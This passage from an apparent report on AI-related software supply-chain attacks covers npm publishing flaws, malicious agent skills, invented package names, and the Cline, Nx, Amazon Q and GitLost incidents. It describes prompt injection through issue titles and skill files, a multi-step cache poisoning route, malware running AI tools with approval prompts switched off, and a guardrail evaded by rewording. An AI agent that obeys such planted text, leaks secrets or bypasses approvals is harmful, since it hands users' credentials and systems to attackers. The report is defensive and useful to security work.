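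The affected repositories contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Computers use the signature to check that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief with a certificate could try to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates, so everyone using its Mac apps had to update them. It waited until 12 June to revoke the old Mac certificate because revoking it sooner could have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. In the meantime, it arranged for Apple's notarization service, which checks Mac apps before release, to refuse new apps signed with that certificate.

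OpenAI had already started introducing defenses against this kind of attack, including a waiting period for new packages. It says these defenses would have prevented the download, but the two devices had not received them yet.

### Trusted publishing and its limits

To set up trusted publishing on npm, a maintainer registers a repository and the name of the workflow file that publishes the package. When the workflow runs, npm exchanges the workflow's GitHub identity token for a short-lived publishing credential. Trusted publishing could have prevented the durabletask attack as SafeDep describes it, if Microsoft had also revoked the old token. npm still accepts traditional tokens after a maintainer sets up trusted publishing, and recommends turning them off separately.

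The same documentation says that the short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused". This is too strong, because the TanStack attacker took such a token from a running job and used it before it expired.

An attacker may not need to extract a token, because permission to change a repository can be enough to publish from it. On 1 June, someone with a compromised maintainer account added a fake release workflow to temporary branches of a Red Hat project and published more than 30 infected packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that npm's trusted publishing accepted them. In September, an attacker with a maintainer's account changed the release workflow of dforge-mcp, an MCP server, so that any change to the main branch would publish a new version.

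npm's implementation also had a flaw that let a stranger publish without breaking into the maintainer's account. The company Bloom Security reported it in June, and Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes how it worked. npm identified a trusted repository by its name, for example "anna/date-tools". If Anna renamed her account or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. A stranger could then register it, add a workflow file with the expected name and receive a publishing credential for Anna's package. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm didn't check that number.

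Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages only several hundred per package, but one widely installed package could be enough for an attack. Bloom demonstrated the method on its own packages, and nobody knows whether criminals used it.

GitHub, which owns npm, already knew that the new owner of a recycled repository name might gain access meant for the previous owner. In April, GitHub (2026) announced that it would prevent this by adding permanent numbers to the repository names in the identity tokens it issues for cloud services. It announced the npm fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. A new trusted publishing setup now expires unless the maintainer publishes with it within two days, and the first release ties the setup to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't say in its statement whether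 older setups received the same protection, so maintainers who have renamed or moved a repository should delete the setup and create it again. Bloom says that npm's connection to GitLab, another code-hosting service, has the same weakness.

Bloom argues that AI agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install packages that nobody has reviewed. It estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. That package was vulnerable to takeover but did not necessarily contain malware.

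**Staged publishing**, which npm introduced in May 2026, addresses the larger problem of a hijacked pipeline. The pipeline uploads a new version, but the public can't install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. An attacker who steals a publishing token from the pipeline can't use it to approve the release. If TanStack had allowed only staged releases, its attacker would have needed a maintainer to approve the malicious versions. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that maintainers can approve a release only after a malware scan.

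The drawback of staged publishing is that a person has to take part in every release, and someone who approves releases routinely may not examine the files. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that staged and trusted publishing were both optional and unevenly adopted.

### Build records, disposable machines and outbound connections

**Signed build records**, also called provenance attestations, show which repository and workflow produced a package, which helps expose uploads that bypass the normal pipeline. The durabletask attacker could not have produced a valid record of a build by Microsoft's workflow with a stolen token alone. In an attack through the npm naming flaw, the record would have shown the stranger's repository, which a careful user could have noticed when installing the package.

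However, the malicious TanStack, Red Hat and dforge-mcp releases all carried valid provenance records, because the projects' own build systems had produced them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* quotes a report on dforge-mcp by the security company CloudSEK, which explains that provenance shows where software was built, "not whether its source was honest". A stricter check that accepted only builds from the main branch would have rejected the Red Hat releases, but the dforge-mcp attacker could change the main branch.

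**Disposable build machines** start from a clean copy for each job and are deleted afterwards. This removes any backdoor and keeps one job's malware away from the next job's credentials. It doesn't prevent theft during the job, and the agent-framework malware needed only one outgoing request to send everything it had collected. Paulsen therefore also recommends credentials that expire within an hour, although a thief can do a lot of damage in that time.

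A shared cache can also undo the isolation, as it did at TanStack, because files from one job survive into another. npm advises against using any cache in release builds, although builds are slower without one. Since June, GitHub has restricted the ability of less trusted workflows to change a shared cache. It also planned to change the default for public repositories on 2 December to block the trigger used against TanStack.

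**Limiting outbound connections** to an approved list could have stopped the agent-framework malware from sending out the data it collected. It sent the data to webhook.site, a public service for testing web requests that few release builds need to contact. The limit has to be enforced outside the program being built, since malware could change a setting within it. Someone also has to maintain the list, and a build will fail if it needs an unapproved address.

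Paulsen says that with these measures in place, a compromised package has "very little to steal and nowhere to send it". The claim that it has nowhere to send data is too optimistic. SC Media reports that the August worm uploaded stolen data to a public repository on GitHub, a site that many build systems must be able to reach. Blocking such uploads would require restricting which repositories and accounts a job can write to, as well as which sites it can contact. When GitHub described its own network firewall for builds in 2026, the preview version recorded outbound traffic but did not block it.

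## Skill registries, 2026: malicious add-ons for agents

Agents can install skills from public registries, much as programs install packages from PyPI or npm. These registries have grown quickly. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) counts more than 1.6 million skills on SkillsMP, one of the largest, and over 64,000 on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. Attackers now use these registries too, and some don't need to put malicious code in the skill itself.

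### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, has a short description followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and images. The agent reads the description when a session starts, loads the instructions when a user's request matches the description, and runs the scripts if the instructions call for them.

Snyk points out that a skill gets the agent's own access to the command line, files and stored credentials. Ordinary packages can often reach the same things, as the LiteLLM malware did in March. But a skill's author can also give the agent instructions, which it treats as trusted guidance. The user installs these instructions on purpose, whereas the attacker in the Cline incident of February 2026 had to hide instructions in outside text that an agent would read.

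Suppose a skill for converting spreadsheets includes a sentence with a link to a required helper program, which the agent downloads and runs. Even if the helper steals passwords, the skill folder contains only that sentence and link, and many honest skills include something similar. An attacker can also skip the helper and ask the agent to include a configuration file in a "diagnostic report", because the agent will write the necessary commands itself. A scanner that looks for malicious code finds none in either case. It would have to judge whether the request makes sense for a spreadsheet converter, which Guo and colleagues consider the root difficulty in detecting malicious skills.

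### The skills.sh campaign

In August 2026, the security company Zenity described a campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the campaign's dates.

On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organization with a name close to Paperclip's and copied the tool's entire source code, including its skills. The copied skills began collecting installs on skills.sh by 5 July. On 6 July the attacker added malicious code to the copied Paperclip server, but the skills stayed harmless until 11 July, when the attacker put an altered setup guide in seven places. The skills were on the registry's trending list that day.

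The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, so anyone who read only those would have seen nothing wrong. They sent the agent to the setup guide only if Paperclip needed installing or starting. Skill authors often split instructions this way so that the agent loads only what it needs. In the guide, the attacker presented the fake repository as the only supported source and gave a command that downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server. On a Mac or Linux machine, that program searched 127 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials, publishing tokens and other secrets, and sent back what it found.

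The attacker also published two PyPI packages with a similar credential stealer. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills lasted three weeks. This may be partly because the packages contained the stealer itself, whereas the skills only contained instructions to fetch it. Zenity found the malicious skills on 1 August by running a large batch of skills in a contained environment and watching what they did.

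Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. This stopped new installs but didn't delete the copies already on users' disks. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users have to remove those copies themselves. Other repositories may also have copied the instructions. Zenity advises replacing every credential the malware could have reached, unless the user can rule out that it ran.

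By the time of the removal, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip family. Like the LiteLLM download figures, this is not a count of victims. The registry counts every install, so a developer who sets up three machines is counted three times. The total also combines several skills from the same repository that referred to one another. Individual skills repeatedly showed close to 300,000 installs each, as one would expect if most users installed the whole family at once. In that case, there would be closer to 300,000 separate installations, and fewer people than that.

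Many of those people would not have lost anything. Installs before 11 July delivered clean skill files, and later installs did harm only if something triggered the malware, such as an agent following the setup guide. Zenity doesn't know how many victims there were.

### ClawHub, postmark-mcp and PromptMink

The skills.sh attacker waited before adding malicious instructions. In three other campaigns, the attackers put the malicious part in different places or added it at different times, which affects what a check before installation could have found.

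On ClawHub, most of the malicious skills were harmful from the start. According to OpenSourceMalware, the first 28 appeared between 27 and 29 January 2026, and a second group of 386 followed over the next few days. The security company Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on the registry and found 341 malicious ones (about 12%), 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By mid-February, it had found 824 among more than 10,700 skills (about 8%).

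Most of these skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarizers, and listed a fake "prerequisite" to install first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open. On a Mac, it was a command that, once pasted into the terminal, installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 81% of them.

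ClawHub responded by adding automated checks with VirusTotal (a Google service that runs files through many antivirus engines) and its own ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May. In one, the attacker had padded the file containing the malicious command with 22 megabytes of filler, making it too large for many scanners to process.

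The fake email tool postmark-mcp, from September 2025, was an MCP server on npm that impersonated the email service Postmark. After fifteen clean versions, its developer added a line in version 1.0.16 that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside server, so the attack needed no separate malware. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the exposed emails could include password reset links.

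Accounts of how long the package was harmless are hard to reconcile. ThaiCERT dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version, but The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* says that before then people were downloading it about 1,500 times a week. Either way, anyone who inspected an early version would have found it clean. The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared nine days after the malicious release.

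*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes the two layers of npm packages used in the PromptMink campaign. Developers chose the outer packages, which offered working cryptocurrency functions and contained no malware but listed malicious packages as dependencies. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and pointed the outer package to it. This let the outer package keep its reputation, and it could stay clean indefinitely. Pezo, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months and attributes them to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

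On 28 February 2026, a code change that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author added one of the outer packages to openpaw-graveyard, a program that trades cryptocurrency autonomously. The package brought in malware that collected secrets and could give the attackers access to users' wallets.

Pezo suspects that the attackers wrote the packages' documentation to attract coding agents. Another agent's post on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, supports this a little. The agent wrote that it had used the same package for a function it needed. But the co-author label doesn't show whether Claude or the human developer chose the package, and persuasive documentation attracts people too.

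### Package names that models invent

A coding model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker asks models for code, notes the invented names and registers packages containing malware under those names. The next developer or agent to follow the same recommendation installs the malware.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models in April 2026 on about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they recommended against PyPI and npm. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were of packages that did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registers one of those could reach users of several AI companies. The models answered without looking anything up, and an agent that searches the registry first might invent fewer names.

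People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who registered them as a precaution. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware. npm now holds 13 of these, which should keep attackers from reusing them.

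Smaller models that people run on their own computers may do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that 21.7% of the packages such models suggested were invented or suspicious. About half of these, roughly 11% of all suggestions, didn't exist. The rest were real packages that a classifier flagged because of their metadata, which doesn't prove they were malicious. The most common was "pil", the name Python code uses for the image library Pillow.

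Skills can spread an invented package name much further than a single chat can. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen of Aikido, describes one such name, react-codeshift, apparently a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. According to Aikido, the name first appeared in a batch of 47 skills written by a language model. People copied and translated the skills, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 GitHub repositories. Eriksen registered it as an empty package before an attacker could, and it began receiving downloads, some of them from agents.

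Checking that a package exists is a weak defense because an attacker can pass the check by registering the name. A waiting period helps only while the package is new. TechRadar reports that Zenity also found hundreds of reserved, empty package names. An attacker could let such a package age before adding malware. An internal mirror that admits only approved packages avoids this problem.

### Careless and malicious credential leaks

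Skills can also expose credentials by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP, a tenth of the registry in February 2026. The team searched the text and code for signs of risky credential handling and found 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox with fake, traceable credentials, three times on a normal task and three times with hostile instructions in the material it processed. Three researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously, comparing what each one did with its description.

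They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample:

| | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 437 | 83 |
| Share of the sample | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Separate problems found | 1,371 | 337 |
| Most common problem | Printing credentials in program output | Code for remote control of the machine |

Printing accounted for 73.5% of the problems caused by carelessness. Programmers often print a value such as an access token to check that their code works, then forget to remove the line. In an ordinary program, the token may only appear on the user's screen. An agent's harness also passes it to the model with the rest of the output, and an attacker who injects an instruction into the conversation may be able to extract the token.

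Developers had written credentials directly into the files of 107 of the careless skills, some of which also printed credentials. About 72% of these 107 skills showed signs of AI-assisted programming. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread the practice, but they don't report how common such signs are among skills without the problem, so the figure is weak evidence on whether AI makes it worse.

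More than a third of the malicious skills combined several techniques, typically disguised code followed by a way to control the machine remotely. One skill, advertised as a weather forecast tool, sent the user's credential file to an outside address.

The study probably missed some malicious skills, since code can stay inactive during a test. Its 0.5% figure isn't comparable with Koi's 12% for ClawHub, because the study covered a different registry and counted only skills that leak credentials. The researchers call 89.6% of the affected skills exploitable, meaning that fake credentials leaked in the sandbox, not that anyone had stolen real ones.

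SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills after the researchers reported them, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where files contained credentials. But credentials that developers had deleted from the original repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies, so the credentials' owners also have to revoke them.

### What the proposed safeguards miss

Reviewing every update, not just the first version, could have caught both the altered setup guide on skills.sh and the extra line in postmark-mcp. Such review fails when the harmful part is outside the add-on. One of the ClawHub skills that Unit 42 found, money-radar, gave financial advice. On each use, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server, with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without updating the skill. Thorough review is also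 slow, and Guo and colleagues report that major registries receive over 500 new skills a day.

Signed authorship, like signed build records, can be genuine even when the software is malicious. The skills.sh attacker used trusted publishing to release one of the PyPI packages from a repository the attacker owned. A signature helps if the user knows which publisher to expect. Postmark's customers had no genuine npm package to compare with, because the company hadn't published one.

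With declared permissions, each skill would have to list what it needs, such as network access or the right to send email. The list would restrict the skill only if the agent's harness enforced it. ClawHub's *PRISM OS SDK* (2026), an audit page for a financial skill, reports that the documentation promised "Data retrieval only" although the code could trade. The audit found the code apparently legitimate and passed the skill. Enforcement wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, since an email tool needs permission to send email. To block the hidden copies, the harness would have had to check each message's recipients.

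Scanners face a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Guo and colleagues ran nine scanners, some in two modes, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that they treated as harmless. These are some of the results:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
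| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Even the best of these scanners would be hard to use alone. If 50 out of 10,000 skills were malicious, Sentry's scanner would catch about 49 of them but also flag more than 2,300 harmless ones. VirusTotal's false-alarm rate is low partly because the harmless skills in the test had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

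VirusTotal did much better on the 703 real malicious skills, catching 87.9%. Most of those came from a few campaigns that delivered recognizable malware. The researchers generated most of the other test skills to cover a wider range of attacks, including ones written entirely in plain language, which most scanners caught less often. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but only 74.8% of those in plain language. According to the paper's abstract, the best scanner also collapses on plain-language attacks, but in the detailed results Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of them.

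These rates drop sharply when attackers adapt. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised real malicious skills without changing what the skills did. Their most effective method got more than 90% of them past every scanner tested. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) put harmful instructions into images instead of text. Five public scanners flagged at most 11.1% of those skills, mostly for content that was already in the clean versions.

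Tests that run a skill in a sandbox are harder to fool than those that only read its files, because malware eventually has to act. Ji and colleagues' own tool caught 97% of attacks in one benchmark, with 2% false alarms, and 87% of a set of real malicious skills. *SkillSentry* (2026) runs the same task with and without the skill and looks for harmful effects that appear only with it. In May, ClawHub's *CLAWLOGIC Trader* (2026) noted that ClawHub's scanner, ClawScan, "does not execute the skill". Sandbox tests take longer than reading files, and they can miss harm that depends on a later date, a particular user or a change on the publisher's server. Zenity (2026) says it found dozens of malicious skills through sandbox testing, but it was launching its own testing service at the time.

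Isolation limits the damage when the other checks fail. Chen and colleagues propose giving the model and the skill's code separate memory and network access, and removing credentials from program output before the model sees it. On skills.sh, a skill confined to one project folder could not have read the user's SSH keys. But many skills need some credentials to be useful, and a malicious skill can still misuse those.

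Isolation also does little to stop a skill from causing harm through actions the agent is allowed to take. The ClawHub skill letssendit had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so the operator could buy a new token cheaply before its public launch. Such a skill doesn't need to steal files if the agent can make payments. ClawHub's audit of the CLAWLOGIC trading skill recommended a separate wallet with little money in it, strict limits on each trade and explicit approval before every transaction.

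## Cline, February 2026: hidden instructions that led to a poisoned release

Cline is an open-source coding tool with about five million installs. It used an agent to sort incoming bug reports, so an outsider could reach the agent just by filing one. A weakness in the agent made it possible to reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. On 17 February 2026, someone used one of those credentials to release a version of Cline that installed a second agent on users' machines.

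### From a bug report to a publishing token

Cline's users report bugs on GitHub by opening an "issue", which has a title and a description. On 21 December 2025, the company added an automated job that had Claude sort each new issue and write a first reply. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, says that any GitHub user could trigger this job and that Claude could run shell commands during it.

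The job copied the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how an attacker could exploit this by writing an issue title that looked like an error message and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The attacker would control the package, and its installation script would run before Claude could inspect it.

That alone would have gained the attacker little. The job could read the source code, which was public anyway, and write on issues, and the main secret within reach was Cline's API key for Claude. The publishing tokens were in a different job, which released a "nightly" test version at about 02:00 UTC. But both jobs used the same build cache, the kind of shared store through which an attacker entered TanStack's release process three months later. The route to the tokens had three steps:

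1. The attacker's code fills the cache with junk, so GitHub deletes the genuine files to make room.
2. The code saves altered files under the names that the nightly job looks for.
3. The nightly job loads those files, and the attacker's code runs inside it and copies the tokens.

The nightly tokens could also publish the ordinary version of Cline. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which carry Cline's editor extension, tie a token to a publisher rather than a single product. On npm, the nightly and ordinary versions of Cline's command-line tool shared one package name.

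### The token that stayed active

Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable job within 30 minutes and started replacing its tokens.

Cline replaced the marketplace tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked their work on an npm page that didn't list the exposed token, so they saw no active tokens. The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked everything.

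At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public advisory, gives the same time. Apart from the version number, the attacker's only change was to make installing Cline also install OpenClaw, the agent served by the ClawHub registry. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later.

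StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft's threat researchers noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. As with LiteLLM, the number of people affected was probably lower than the number of downloads.

Rizwan considers the harm to users low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the package matched the previous release. That is fair, but the outcome depended on the attacker's choice of payload, since the attacker could have used the same token to publish a credential stealer.

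### What Khan demonstrated and what the attacker did

Khan tested only the beginning of the attack. He copied Cline's repository and ran the sorting job there with his own API key, and Claude carried out the planted command in every attempt. He did not touch Cline's real cache or tokens. He inferred the remaining steps from Cline's configuration files, although he had used the same cache technique successfully when reporting flaws to other projects.

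Someone else apparently carried out a cache attack on Cline before Khan published anything. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way, which Khan recognized as a trace of Cacheract, a tool he had released himself to demonstrate such attacks. He couldn't establish whether the intruder got in through the sorting agent, though he calls it the most obvious path.

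Rizwan describes the weakness in detail but doesn't say how the third party obtained the token. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had found. That is the most likely explanation, but neither Khan nor Rizwan identifies an issue that contained the hidden instructions. The anonymous email fits a theft in late January or early February. Its claim about npm was consistent with what happened a week later, but its claim about OpenVSX conflicts with Cline's statement that the company had already replaced that token.

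### Why the model can't reliably reject the instruction

If the attacker did use the agent, they did not have to break a password at any step. The agent had permission to run commands, so the attacker only had to supply text. The stolen token was valid, so npm accepted the release as Cline's. Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. *GitInject* (2026) describes the same conditions in build pipelines generally, where agents read bug reports and proposed code from strangers while holding a token for the repository.

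An attack on the build tool Nx in August 2025 also started with a title, but no AI model processed that title. Nx had a job that checked the titles of proposed code changes. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that GitHub pasted the title into a shell command before passing the command to the shell, so the shell also ran any command in the title. Programmers can prevent this by passing the title to the shell as a separate value.

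Cline had no equivalent repair because, as with the CV in David C's example, the model receives the instructions and the stranger's issue title as one text. Banning the agent from acting on anything in a bug report would also make it much less useful. If a user writes that a crash happens only after installing a certain package, for example, installing that package is a sensible way to investigate.

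Models refuse many such attacks, but some refuse far more than others. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models on eight scenarios, running each scenario five times and counting it as a failure if the model attempted the dangerous action even once. The 14 models that completed the test refused between 38% and 100% of the scenarios. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all of them, while its Opus 4.8, the most expensive model tested, refused half.

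The length of the text around a hidden instruction also mattered. Kodathala hid a request to leak data in a harmless log. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was a few hundred words long but tried to comply once it reached about 3,000. A separate filter for harmful content caught only four of the eight attacks because most of them read like ordinary requests.

### Amazon Q and Nx, 2025: prompts inside the malicious code

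In two incidents in 2025, attackers gained access by conventional means and then distributed instructions for the victims' own AI tools. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* treats both as examples of a new type of malware that contains prompts and relies on a model to act on them.

The first involved the VS Code editor extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Red Hot Cyber reports that a hacker inserted code into the extension on 13 July and that Amazon released it four days later in version 1.84.0. The code contained a prompt telling the assistant to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to a GitHub token with excessive permissions in the extension's build configuration, which let the hacker change the source code.

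A syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater". The extension had been installed more than 950,000 times over its whole history, but nobody is known to have lost data.

The Nx attack did far more damage. The attackers ran commands through the title to obtain a GitHub token that could change the repository. They used it to start the project's publishing job with their own script, which copied the npm token. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* reports that they published malicious versions of several Nx packages on 26 August and that these stayed online for four hours. People and build systems install Nx about six million times a week.

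The malware collected tokens and other secrets directly. It also looked for command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started them with their approval prompts switched off and instructed them to list files that might hold secrets. It then uploaded the results to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and researchers verified over 2,000 of those secrets. The AI search contributed little to this. About half the victims had one of the AI tools, Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and some searches covered only Nx's own folder. The models helped steal data in under a quarter of cases. Among the 20,000 files the malware uploaded, Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. The attackers rewrote the prompt during the attack, and one version, which claimed to be part of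 an authorized security test, led to refusals.

Slow revocation worsened the damage, as it later did at Cline. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took the repositories down. Attackers used such tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows, July 2026

In July 2026 the security company Noma showed that an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows could leak private data without running any of the attacker's code. The feature, launched in February, lets developers describe an automated job in plain language for an agent to carry out. Noma named the weakness GitLost.

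The agent in Noma's test started when a person or an automatic rule assigned an issue. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), it read the issue, could reply with a public comment, and had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers opened an issue that looked like a note from a sales executive and asked, among other things, what a file in a private repository contained. The agent posted the contents publicly. GitHub's guardrails had blocked other wordings, but the request went through when the researchers added the word "Additionally".

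This was a demonstration with a permissive setup. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a workflow can't read other repositories unless someone gives it an extra token, and Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the tested workflow misconfigured. Even so, the default protections had a gap. GitHub restricts an agent's writes to a set of pre-approved operations, but these include posting comments, and a public comment was enough to cause the leak.

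Noma says no code change can fix GitLost and proposed a warning in the documentation, which GitHub had not added when the findings came out, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Noma is right that no patch will stop the model from being fooled, but code can prevent this particular leak. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflows* describes a filter that restricts an agent to named repositories, or to public ones only, and the system enforces it regardless of the model's output. *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos* reports that Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's research, attributes the problem to a mismatch between an agent's permissions and its inputs. An agent that reads public issues shouldn't also be able to read private code.

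### Separating public text from secrets

The simplest precaution is to keep secrets out of any job that reads text from the public. Cline nearly did this. Its sorting job had no publishing token, but it shared a cache with a more privileged job, so the two were not truly separate. The precaution therefore also has to cover anything that the exposed job can write and a more privileged job later reads.

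Cline has removed caches from every job that handles publishing credentials. It has also dropped the sorting agent and says that any replacement will have read-only access and no shell. Khan had recommended much the same. But an agent without a shell can't run the software to reproduce a bug.

Separate identities for reading and publishing limit what an attacker gains if the first defense fails. Khan suggests releasing nightly versions under their own package name and publisher account, so that a stolen nightly token can't publish the version most people use. As a precedent, Khan notes in *Copilot or Coconspirator* that jobs started by proposals from Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool, get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets. The separation weakens if one agent reads public reports and passes a summary to another that can publish, because the attacker's instruction may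 survive in the summary.

Cline also switched to trusted publishing, so it no longer has a stored npm token that staff could forget to revoke. This alone wouldn't have prevented the attack Khan described, because the altered cache put the attacker's code inside the publishing job, where it could have taken a short-lived token, as the TanStack attacker did. Nx made the same switch and added a manual approval with two-factor authentication for each release, which is harder to get around.

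A more careful check on 9 February would have prevented the unauthorized release, whatever the agent had done. Cline now confirms that a revoked credential no longer works, rather than relying on a management page.

### Authorization outside the agent

Some agents have to read outside text and take consequential actions in the same task. A customer service agent that issues refunds is one example. For these, several researchers propose that a separate system approve or refuse each action, so that the decision doesn't depend on whether the model has been fooled. Kodathala's aiAuthZ is a gateway of this kind. It runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials, and it works as follows:

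1. The user's software signs each message with a secret key that the gateway also holds. The signature covers the content, the time and a number that works only once, so nobody can alter the message or send it again.
2. When the agent wants to use a tool, it sends the request to the gateway with a reference to the user's latest verified message.
3. The gateway looks up that user's role and checks whether the role may use the tool. It also checks details such as the file path, web address or recipient, and then allows or refuses the request.

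Writing in a document that the owner approved a payment doesn't produce the owner's signature. The gateway can also store passwords and keys and add them only to requests it has approved, so the agent never holds them.

For Cline, the signatures would have mattered less than the policy. Strangers who file bug reports have no key, so the job that sorted those reports would have run under a role chosen by the company. A role without shell access would have blocked the attack, but the company could also have blocked it by removing the shell from the agent's list of tools. Signatures help more when several people instruct the same agent and one of them pretends to be the owner.

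The gateway let through none of the dangerous actions in Kodathala's 15-model test. This mainly confirms that the software works, because the policy barred the simulated user from the tools the attacks needed, as Kodathala acknowledges. A more informative second test used nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate agents in a live test environment. The full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked actions but not signatures blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the real owner was allowed to do. Kodathala built both versions, so the result shows what the signatures add but little about competing products.

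Kodathala tested the gateway with two models on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agents under attack, and allowed payments only to known recipients. The gateway blocked all seven actions that the models attempted on the attacker's behalf, but the attacks also failed without it. It stopped a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks that the models completed fell from 100% to 80%. These figures are rough because the test covered only 20 combinations of task and attack for each model.

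The gateway also controls only the tools that operators connect to it. In tests with two agent programs, Kodathala left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, and the model used those tools and bypassed the gateway. Operators have to disable such tools or cut off every other route to the network. Even then, a series of permitted actions can be harmful in combination, and an instruction injected into the owner's session has whatever authority the policy gives the owner. The gateway also could not have blocked the 17 February release, because the attacker uploaded it directly to npm with a stolen token.

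## Salesloft Drift, August 2025: stolen access tokens of an AI chat service

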